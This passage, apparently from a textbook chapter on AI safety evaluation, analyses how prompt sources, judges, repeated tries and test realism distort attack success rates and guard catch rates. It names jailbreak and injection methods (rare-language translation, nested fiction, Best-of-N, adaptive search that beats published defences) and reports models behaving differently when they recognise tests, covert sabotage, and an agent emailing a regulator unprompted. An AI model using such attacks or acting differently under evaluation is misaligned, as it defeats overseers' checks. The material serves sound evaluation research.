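| Topic | Guard | Human | Generic synthetic | Structured synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| Self-harm | B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| Self-harm | C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |
| Medical advice | A | 67.10% | 1.70% | 78.81% |
| Medical advice | B | 60.27% | 68.40% | 81.41% |
| Medical advice | C | 32.19% | 29.20% | 50.19% |

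All three guards passed the structured prompts most often. For Guard B, the pass rate on self-harm prompts was 43 points higher for the structured set than for the human one. Pass rates for generic synthetic prompts did not differ consistently from those for human prompts. Guard C passed far fewer of the generic self-harm prompts than of the human ones, while Guard A passed slightly more. Knowing only that prompts are model-written is therefore not enough to predict whether the pass rate will rise or fall.

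The source of the prompts also changes which guard looks best. Guard C passed the most human self-harm prompts and Guard B the fewest, but Guard C passed the fewest prompts on both synthetic sets.

The medical results are harder to interpret because, according to *NodeSyn*, the guards have no category for the kind of medical advice it tests, so their developers may have intended them to pass such prompts. The 65-point difference for Guard A may have arisen because the instructions for the generic set called for an attempt to get around a refusal, and Guard A may have reacted to that attempt rather than to the medical question.

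*NodeSyn* suggests that the guards recognise explicit content well but miss subtler requests. The structured prompts could also be milder, and the human review does not rule this out. Reviewers checked whether the prompts were relevant to the topic, and found that all the medical prompts were, while about 2% of the self-harm prompts were about general mental health. A question about how to support someone who self-harms would pass this check, even though a guard should let it through.

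The sets may differ in severity because of how they were built. *NodeSyn* credits its human self-harm prompts to a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so some may be messages from people in distress. Many structured prompts are written from the point of view of researchers or healthcare professionals, who have ordinary reasons to ask about self-harm.

Guard B flagged 86.3% of the human self-harm prompts and 43.7% of the structured ones. If it caught 86.3% of the harmful prompts in both sets and passed every harmless one, then only about half of the structured prompts were harmful. *NodeSyn* doesn't report how many of the structured prompts a guard should have flagged, so readers can't tell how much of the 43-point difference comes from weaker detection.

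The target models' responses give some evidence against this explanation. *NodeSyn* sent the same prompts to four chatbots and used a language model to rate the answers. Averaged across the chatbots, 16.5% of answers to the structured self-harm prompts were unsafe, compared with 7.9% for the human prompts and 5.1% for the generic ones. If the structured prompts were mostly harmless, one might expect fewer unsafe answers.

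But the rating rules could also produce this pattern with milder prompts. An answer could count as "risky", and therefore unsafe, if it discussed self-harm without offering sources of help. A chatbot might answer a researcher's question factually without mentioning a helpline, but it would be much more likely to mention one when replying to someone in distress. The structured prompts could then have a higher failure rate because they sounded less urgent.

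The guards found far fewer problems in the answers. Guards B and C flagged 4.21% and 1.44% of answers to structured prompts, compared with 2.08% and 0.60% of answers to human prompts. *NodeSyn* reports a significant increase in flagged answers in every comparison (p < 0.0001). However, Guard B flagged 4.16% of answers in the generic set, almost the same as the 4.21% in the structured set. A difference that small would need more than four million answers in each set to reach that significance level, and *NodeSyn* rated 4,459 in total.

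*NodeSyn* also includes a narrower comparison, between structured sets made by the same general method with two and three levels of subtopic. For self-harm, adding the third level raised the average share of unsafe answers from 13.8% to 16.5%. The generic set's share was 5.1%, so most of the three-level set's increase over it came from other parts of the method, such as the user groups and countries.

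### Three figures for GPT-5.6's robustness

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how one model can look almost invulnerable or only moderately robust to prompt injection, depending on the attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it partly on attacks from GPT-Red, their automated attacker, and then tested it on several collections:

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Written against GPT-5.6? | Attacks resisted |
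|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from a 2025 competition | People | No | 100% |
| New exercise in the same kind of scenario | GPT-Red | Yes | Over 96% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mostly GPT-Red | Apparently not | Just over 50% to 89% |

The competition attacks come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models to plant harmful instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

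Dziemian and colleagues built a reusable benchmark by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. There were often fewer than nine to sample for the most robust models, so many of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks are ones that worked on weaker models. Wallace and colleagues replayed competition attacks that used function calls, which let a model operate external software. The grader counted one attack on GPT-5.6 as successful, but a human check found that this was an error and that the model had resisted all of them.

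The people who wrote these attacks adapted them to models from 2025 and had no chance to try new ideas on GPT-5.6. A perfect score on a replay shows that the old attacks no longer work, but not how often the same people would succeed if they could attack GPT-5.6 directly. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly. The organisers repeated the competition five times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the 2025 attacks are no longer the most recent.

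In the new exercise, GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6, study the response and revise it. Its attack success rate was below 4%. The difference from the human set is small in percentage points, but if each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 87%.

This test changed both the writer and the opportunity to adapt, so the difference of up to 4 points cannot show whether GPT-Red writes better attacks than people. Wallace and colleagues also left out the safeguards that surround the model in real products, which makes attacks easier. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an equally capable attacker with an unfamiliar style might succeed more often.

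The lowest figures come from the held-out sets, partly because Wallace and colleagues chose some of the attacks for their strength. They ran each attack several times against a defender model and averaged its success rate. The weaker half went into GPT-5.6's training and the stronger half into a test set.

Suppose ten attacks succeed 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time. The average success rate is 55% for all ten, 30% for the weaker half and 80% for the stronger half. The filtering formula from the previous section describes this effect when the filter keeps the attacks most likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues call the strong test attacks "IID", which normally means that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but sorting the attacks by strength makes the two distributions differ. GPT-5.6 would probably resist a larger share of GPT-Red's attacks if the test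 used a random sample.

The other held-out sets contain unfamiliar tasks. Wallace and colleagues left one dataset from each main area, such as web search, out of training. They also left out all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. Low scores on these sets may therefore be due to the tasks as much as the attacks. Grading errors and ambiguous cases also make a perfect score impossible on some sets.

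GPT-Red was the attacker in the exercise that had an attack success rate below 4%. It was also the main source of the held-out attacks, some of which succeeded nearly half the time. Selection and unfamiliar tasks can therefore change the measured rate a lot, even when the same model writes the attacks. Comparing human and machine attackers would require both to attack GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts and the same chance to learn from its responses.

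## Do machine-made prompts change how the judge and the target model behave?

Prompts can also affect a measured rate by changing how the target and the judge behave. The target may respond oddly to an oddly worded prompt, which may lead the judge to misclassify the response. The target may also detect that it is being tested if a prompt looks artificial.

### How a judge's errors change the attack success rate

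Let a be the share of attacks that truly succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those successes that it recognises, and FPR stands for its false positive rate. True successes that the judge recognises then make up TPR × a of all attacks, and failures that it miscounts make up FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives the rate that the tester can expect to report:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

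Suppose 10% of attacks truly succeed and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected ASR is 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. The tester then switches to a generator whose prompts draw stranger responses, and the judge's FPR rises to 25%. The expected ASR is now 9% + 22.5% = 31.5%, although the true success rate is still 10%.

False positives matter most for safe targets, because more attacks fail and the judge can mistake those failures for successes. If no attack succeeds, the expected ASR equals the FPR.

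A judge with the same error rates everywhere would still rank targets correctly if its TPR exceeded its FPR. It would only shrink the differences between their ASRs, multiplying them by TPR − FPR. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between targets or between attacks, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that this can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on each target. In their example, half of the attacks truly succeed on each of two targets and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected measured ASR is 46% for one target and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first target, and 90% and 30% on the second.

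They also collect real cases of uneven judging errors. Two judges often scored Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Some judges count invented, useless answers as successes, and attacks that add nonsense text to a prompt may produce more of those answers.

### The same attacks under three judges

Machine-translated prompts are an extreme example of prompts that change the kind of response the judge sees. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B judged responses using the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring method that checks whether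 a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses picked by the classifier's selection step. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated the request as a translation task. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

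These results don't show which judge is most accurate overall, because nobody labeled the full set of responses by hand. The judges also differed in how they handled multiple responses to the same request. Qwen3-30B may have been biased, since it both wrote the persuasive rewrites and judged the responses to them, and it rated that attack highest.

Odd responses can occur without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times. Under keyword matching, no request had succeeded in a single attempt, but all 50 succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, 50% did. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

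### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) claims that judges perform only slightly better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks. It used 100 requests from HarmBench and four open target models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were plain requests, two methods that optimise a string of added characters, PAIR, in which a model refines its prompts, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations in spelling.

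People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The study counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful and compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and target, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

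The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), and it depended on the combination of attack and target model. When the prompts were plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from Gemma 27B. A different threshold would not have made JailJudge reliable, because its AUC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The AUC was lowest for the attack that used a judge's scores to optimise its prompts.

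The headline result depends heavily on how the study chose the responses. Another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, first scored every response, and people labeled only those it scored as harmful. This saved a lot of labour, because most attacks fail in obvious ways. It also removed easy cases, such as plain refusals, and kept harmless responses that this judge had wrongly scored as harmful. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, the other four will do badly on that set even if they do well on ordinary responses.

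In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. Judge A decides which responses people will label, and the tester wants to know how accurate judge B is.

| Kind of response | Number | Judge B is right about |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by A | 90 | 83 |
| Harmful, missed by A | 10 | 7 |
| Harmless, flagged by A | 90 | 20 |
| Harmless, passed by A | 810 | 790 |

Judge B is right about 900 of the 1,000 responses (90%), but only 103 of the 180 that A flagged (57%).

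*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that real judges share mistakes in this way. Three of its judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. It concludes from such results that a panel of judges is not enough to fix the problem, which seems right for responses of this kind.

The study still gives good reason to worry about false positives. Of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT scored as harmful, people rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful and the other 5,205 as harmless. (The paper seems to have swapped the percentages for the two groups.) The 22% figure depends on how many of the responses came from each attack.

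Nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the data show little about the harmful responses it missed, and the study cannot supply the TPR and FPR that the formula needs. Instead, the study corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. For single responses, this product equals TPR × a, so it excludes false positives but also every success that the judge missed.

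In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. A large fall is plausible because, with 10,000 tries, even an FPR of 0.1% makes at least one false positive almost certain. But the correction can be too harsh when a request has several flagged responses. If each had an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, ten of them would include at least one real success more than 90% of the time. The study makes a similar point and recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

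Judges have done much better on other human-labeled sets. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 400 responses that included refusals. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and a version of StrongREJECT with a different underlying model agreed 89.5% of the time. On a second set, of 330 responses without refusals, that StrongREJECT version reached 93.0%.

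A judge can therefore still do better than chance when refusals are left out. Choosing responses by another judge's verdict may hurt performance more, although Mu's targets and attacks were also different. The 93.0% is less impressive than it looks, because only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded and a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have scored 78%.

Even an accurate judge can badly distort a low ASR. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that process audio, had people label 500 responses, including some the judge had called safe, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge correctly flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so it agreed with the human labels 90.8% of the time. If those error rates held for a target on which 5% of attacks truly succeeded, the expected measured ASR would be about 18%.

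### Can a target model recognise a test?

Possible clues that a conversation is a test include artificial wording, an unusual system prompt, and tool outputs that don't look like those of real software. If a target model reacts to such clues, the same kind of request may succeed at a different rate in the test than in real use.

If every prompt in a test set looks artificial, reweighting the prompts can't show how the target responds to natural-looking ones. Suppose a target gives harmful answers to 4% of disguised requests when it detects a test, and to 12% otherwise. If all the prompts look artificial enough for the target to detect the test, the tester will measure 4% for disguised requests, whatever share of the set they make up.

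In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell test transcripts from real ones. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models which ones came from tests. The best AUC was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent.

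Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked best, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real task or to measure the model. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

Those figures may overstate how often a target recognises a test during ordinary work. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and treat the result as an upper bound. The test transcripts also included more short question-and-answer exchanges and less coding than the real ones, so the models may have recognised some tests by the type of task.

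The style of a machine-written text affects this judgement too. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models rate real coding sessions in which different models had played the assistant. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41 across the six raters, on a scale where 1 means "test", compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Which model played the assistant explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, mostly through its writing style. The experiment varied only the assistant's side of the conversation, so it doesn't measure how much a generator's style affects ratings of red-team prompts.

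### Does recognising a test change what the target does?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so showing that recognition matters requires changing the model's awareness of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They found a pattern in the activations of open reasoning models that tracked test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it. The models' safety behaviour changed significantly, but the effect differed from model to model.

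Results from other experiments differ on the size of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites three studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions.

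The purpose a model infers for a test may explain part of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. To check whether these statements affected compliance, they inserted one kind or the other into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction.

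A target model may refuse more than it would in use if a prompt seems like a safety test, but comply more if the prompt seems like a test of skill. So a tester who knows only that the target recognised a test can't tell whether the measured attack success rate (ASR) is too high or too low.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested also doesn't reliably show whether testing changes its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that scored as safer on safety benchmarks after researchers fine-tuned them on synthetic documents about how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

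### Realism filters

Some automated tools are now designed to make their tests look more like real use. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of any software the target tries to operate. Petri 2.0 added a realism filter, which scores each of the auditor's messages and sends low-scoring ones back for revision.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called critique refinement. The auditor drafts four versions of each message, and a copy of the target criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers show the target a finished audit next to a real conversation and ask it to choose the more realistic one. The realism win rate is how often it picks the audit, so 50% would mean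 it can't tell them apart.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four targets still judged the real conversation more realistic most of the time. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned during an audit that it might be in a test, yet it judged the ordinary audit more realistic only 1% of the time. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it believes the test is real use.

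Like other filters, this one changed the audits it let through. They became longer, more gradual and less openly harmful, and they strayed further from the intended test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for staying on the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the target, and fell less for the other targets. The cause seems to be the advice GPT-5.5 gave as a critic. It took the purpose of the test into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

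The score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. These changes can't be attributed to awareness alone, because the situations also changed. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator after finding documented wrongdoing. In the realistic audits, those situations no longer came up, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work.

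The same difficulty affects a result from Gram, a similar tool for Gemini agents. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that its developers reduced measured sabotage to almost zero by making the environments more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave. Removing the nudges might have reduced sabotage that much even if the targets had recognised every test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside the real software that coding agents use. For Sonnet 4.6, this raised the realism win rate on coding tests from 9% to 21%, but the target mentioned being tested about as often as before. They then started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the task itself could not reveal the test. Neither method on its own raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated surroundings must still have contained clues.

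### Tests built from real use

A tester who starts from a real conversation doesn't have to invent most of it. LURE, a method published by Ivanov and Africa in 2026, replays a real session between a user and an AI agent and adds a test prompt at the end. In the replay method that OpenAI used for its forecasts, the new model writes the next response in a real conversation. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that LURE is nearly as realistic as genuine conversations, and that under OpenAI's method models mention being tested about as often as they do in ordinary traffic.

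These methods can still leave traces of another model, because the earlier responses in the conversation come from whichever model the user was talking to. Li and colleagues tested whether regenerating the end of a conversation removes these traces. After they replaced the last nine messages, the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked.

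The continuation can also reveal that a session is a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checks for this by comparing the realism win rate of each real session with that of the audit that continues it. A lower rate for the audit means the continuation has made the session look less real. The comparison set of 30 real sessions includes ten in which the agent misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a session as a test.

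## When do these rates support a comparison or a claim about safety?

An attack success rate (ASR) of 5% means that 5% of the attacks tested worked. Developers usually report the rate to support a broader claim, such as that a new model is safer than the old one or that real attackers will seldom succeed. Whether it supports either claim depends on where the prompts came from, how many tries each attack had, and whether the systems being compared faced equivalent tests.

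### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASR to the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors use the patients in a trial to learn about future patients, and testers similarly use a set of attacks to learn about a wider population of attacks. Testers define that population by specifying which harmful requests attackers make and how often (the goal distribution), which responses count as harmful (the success criteria), and what the attacker knows and can do (the conditions).

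Two ASRs can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one fails the first condition, however many patients are in the trial. Mislabeled prompts and uneven judging errors make the measurement inaccurate even when the quantities are comparable. The same two conditions apply to catch rates, where the population is harmful prompts and the outcome is whether the guard flags them.

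Two systems' scores may not be comparable even when both were given the same test, because a developer may have trained one of them on the test prompts. Tests that differ can sometimes still support a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French.

They also warn against comparing categories of harm within one test. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were easier to answer without refusing. If both sets of prompts came from real use in their natural proportions, the comparison would show which kind of request the system more often answers harmfully in practice, but not which safeguard is weaker on equally hard prompts.

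### How many tries does each attack get?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack method, compared with 31% for GCG, an established alternative. Their method leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words. They sampled eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, had one response per request.

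Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% is, in effect, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. If each response has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

An attack that works on 1% of attempts can therefore look nearly perfect. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 optimisation steps had worked.

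They then tested how well repetition works alone. They sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues 50 times without any jailbreak, at a high temperature (a setting that makes responses more random). At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study reached 88%, with about 50 tries per question. The two studies used different judges, and many of the questions were not clearly harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak method should beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design for its success rate.

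The average success rate on a single try is not enough to predict the rate after many. Suppose target A complies with each harmful request on 10% of tries, while target B complies with 30% of requests on half of tries and never with the others. With one try per request, the success rate is 10% for A and 15% for B, so A looks safer. With 20 tries, the share of requests that succeed at least once is 88% for A and 30% for B, so B looks safer. Each ranking is correct for its number of tries.

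Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. A method that makes random changes to the text had a lower ASR than a method called ADV-LLM on the first try, but a higher one by the 15th. To predict such changes, they assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, this gives

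ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − K · N^(−α)

where K is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the ASR rises slowly.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average ASR is 9% after one try, about 74% after 100 tries, and about 89% after 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance of success on each try, the ASR would exceed 99.9% after 100 tries.

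Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR after 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.25 or 1.66 points (the paper gives both figures), compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The prediction assumes independent tries, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure. They also stress that α and β are specific to the chosen set of requests and may change if that set does. A forecast fitted to model-written prompts therefore reflects any bias in how the model wrote them.

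To measure how much success rates vary across individual attacks, Freenor and colleagues had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to a target that also ran on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. Two generators can therefore have the same average ASR even if one produces a few highly reliable attacks and the other produces many unreliable ones, a difference that matters to an attacker.

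Even 50 repeats leave considerable uncertainty about the weakest attacks. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would fail all 50 times in about 60% of cases, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 tries.

### The same prompts can rank two guards either way

Giving two guards the same prompts removes one source of unfairness, but the mix of prompts can still decide the winner. Call the guard in the earlier invented example guard A, and suppose guard B is worse at blunt requests and better at the others:

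| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests caught | 98% | 90% |
| Disguised requests caught | 70% | 72% |
| Indirect requests caught | 40% | 55% |
| **Catch rate on the human mix** | **66.6%** | **70.5%** |
| **Catch rate on the model-written mix** | **88.1%** | **83.8%** |

B leads on the human mix by 3.9 points, and A leads on the model-written mix by about 4.3. If b, d and i are the shares of blunt, disguised and indirect requests, A's lead in percentage points is

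8b − 2d − 15i

A wins on the model-written mix because blunt requests make up 70% of it, compared with only 20% of the human mix. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would narrow the confidence intervals and make the tester more certain of a ranking that may be wrong for real attackers.

A ranking holds for every mix of these three kinds only if the same guard leads on all three. Readers can check this when results are published for each kind, but not from a single overall rate.

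Overall accuracy can hide the same problem in real tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the ten guards, despite its poor score on the new prompts. Prompts from public datasets made up 90% of the test, so they largely determined overall accuracy. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop from public to new prompts. With that drop, a score of just over 40% on the public prompts would have been enough for it to beat Qwen3Guard on the new ones.

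Some changes to a pipeline have little effect on how the tested models rank. *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a panel of models to steer the writing of its test prompts. Its developers replaced three small open models on the panel with three much stronger ones and rebuilt the safety test. Refusal rates moved by an average of 0.1 points, and the ranking of the tested models by refusal rate barely changed. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.928, which means that about 96% of pairs kept their order (τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other). This is good evidence that the choice of panel matters little in that pipeline. But everything else stayed the same, including the model that wrote the prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of changing that model.

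Large differences between systems are more likely than small ones to persist when the test changes. For example, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions caused some middle-ranked models to swap places, while the safest and least safe models kept their ranks.

### When one of the systems helped to shape the test

A shared set of prompts is also unfair if a tester developed it against only one of the systems. Suppose 10% of all candidate attacks work on each of two targets, and half of the attacks that work on one also work on the other. Each target always responds the same way to the same prompt. If a tester keeps only the attacks that work on the first target and replays them on the second, the ASR is 100% for the first and 50% for the second, although the two are equally vulnerable.

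Adding the same number of attacks developed against the second target would bring both rates to 75%. The tie would be correct, but the 75% would still not measure how hard the attacks were to find.

Training can bias a comparison in the other direction. GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a test built from those attacks could favour it over an equally robust model that was not trained on them.

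A model that writes a test for itself or a related model may leave out cases that the generator and the tested model both handle badly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of its textbook on AI evaluation, calls this evaluation circularity.

The clearest measurements come from translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and translate them into English. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations, placing itself 0.26 to 0.55 positions higher on average than the other two models' tests did. When a model only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, its advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 positions.

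Xu and colleagues suggest that each model uses its own habitual wording in languages it handles poorly, and can then translate that wording more easily. They tested only three models, too few to establish how large the effect is in general. They chose less common languages partly because all three models scored too well in the others to show any bias.

In red teaming, the bias could make a model look either more or less safe than it is. A model might write attacks similar to those in its own safety training and so resist them unusually well. Or it might be good at guessing what would work on a copy of itself. *Silencer* (2025), which studied seven models on general benchmarks, found that some tended to score too low on model-written tests. A tester therefore can't assume that a related generator always makes the target look safer, or correct for the relationship by subtracting a fixed amount.

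### Does a search for failures need representative prompts?

Many red-teamers would say their goal is to find out whether anyone can get a model to give usable help with, say, a biological weapon, not to estimate a rate. One confirmed success answers that question, even if the prompt came from a strange generator and no real user would have written it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism.

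For this purpose, a biased generator can help, because a rare failure may never appear in a representative sample. Mode collapse is still a problem, but only because a generator that repeats one idea will miss other failures.

The choice is then between breadth and depth. The Stanford chapter contrasts 50 testers who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. The larger group covers more of the possible failures. The experts produce harder attacks, which better distinguish between models that all resist easy ones. Neither plan is meant to produce attacks in the proportions that real attackers use.

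If someone has checked the response, a successful search proves that a particular version of a system can fail under the test conditions. It does not show how often the failure happens in use. An expert might need ten tries to find a prompt that no customer sends in a year, or one that thousands copy from a website the next day. Fixing that failure also does not show how many others remain.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the reference distribution and none succeeds, the true ASR is probably below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. No such calculation works for 1,000 prompts from an attacker's search, which may have failed because the system is robust or because the attacker was weak or tried the wrong kinds of prompts.

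A high attack success rate (ASR) is better evidence than a low one about what a determined attacker could do. If the judge's labels are correct, the attacker's best result is a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how much more they could achieve.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported ASRs near zero. They had typically tested against fixed collections of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

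Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using methods that revise an attack in response to the results: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

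Some of their most direct comparisons use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that may contain hidden instructions. The fixed attack is a single standard template. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
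|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

On the fixed template, MELON and PIGuard appear to stop every attack, and Protect AI appears to halve the risk. The search succeeds at least 71% of the time against each of them. PIGuard does best, but with it the agent completes only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the detectors would remain even this robust if their developers reduced false positives to a practical level.

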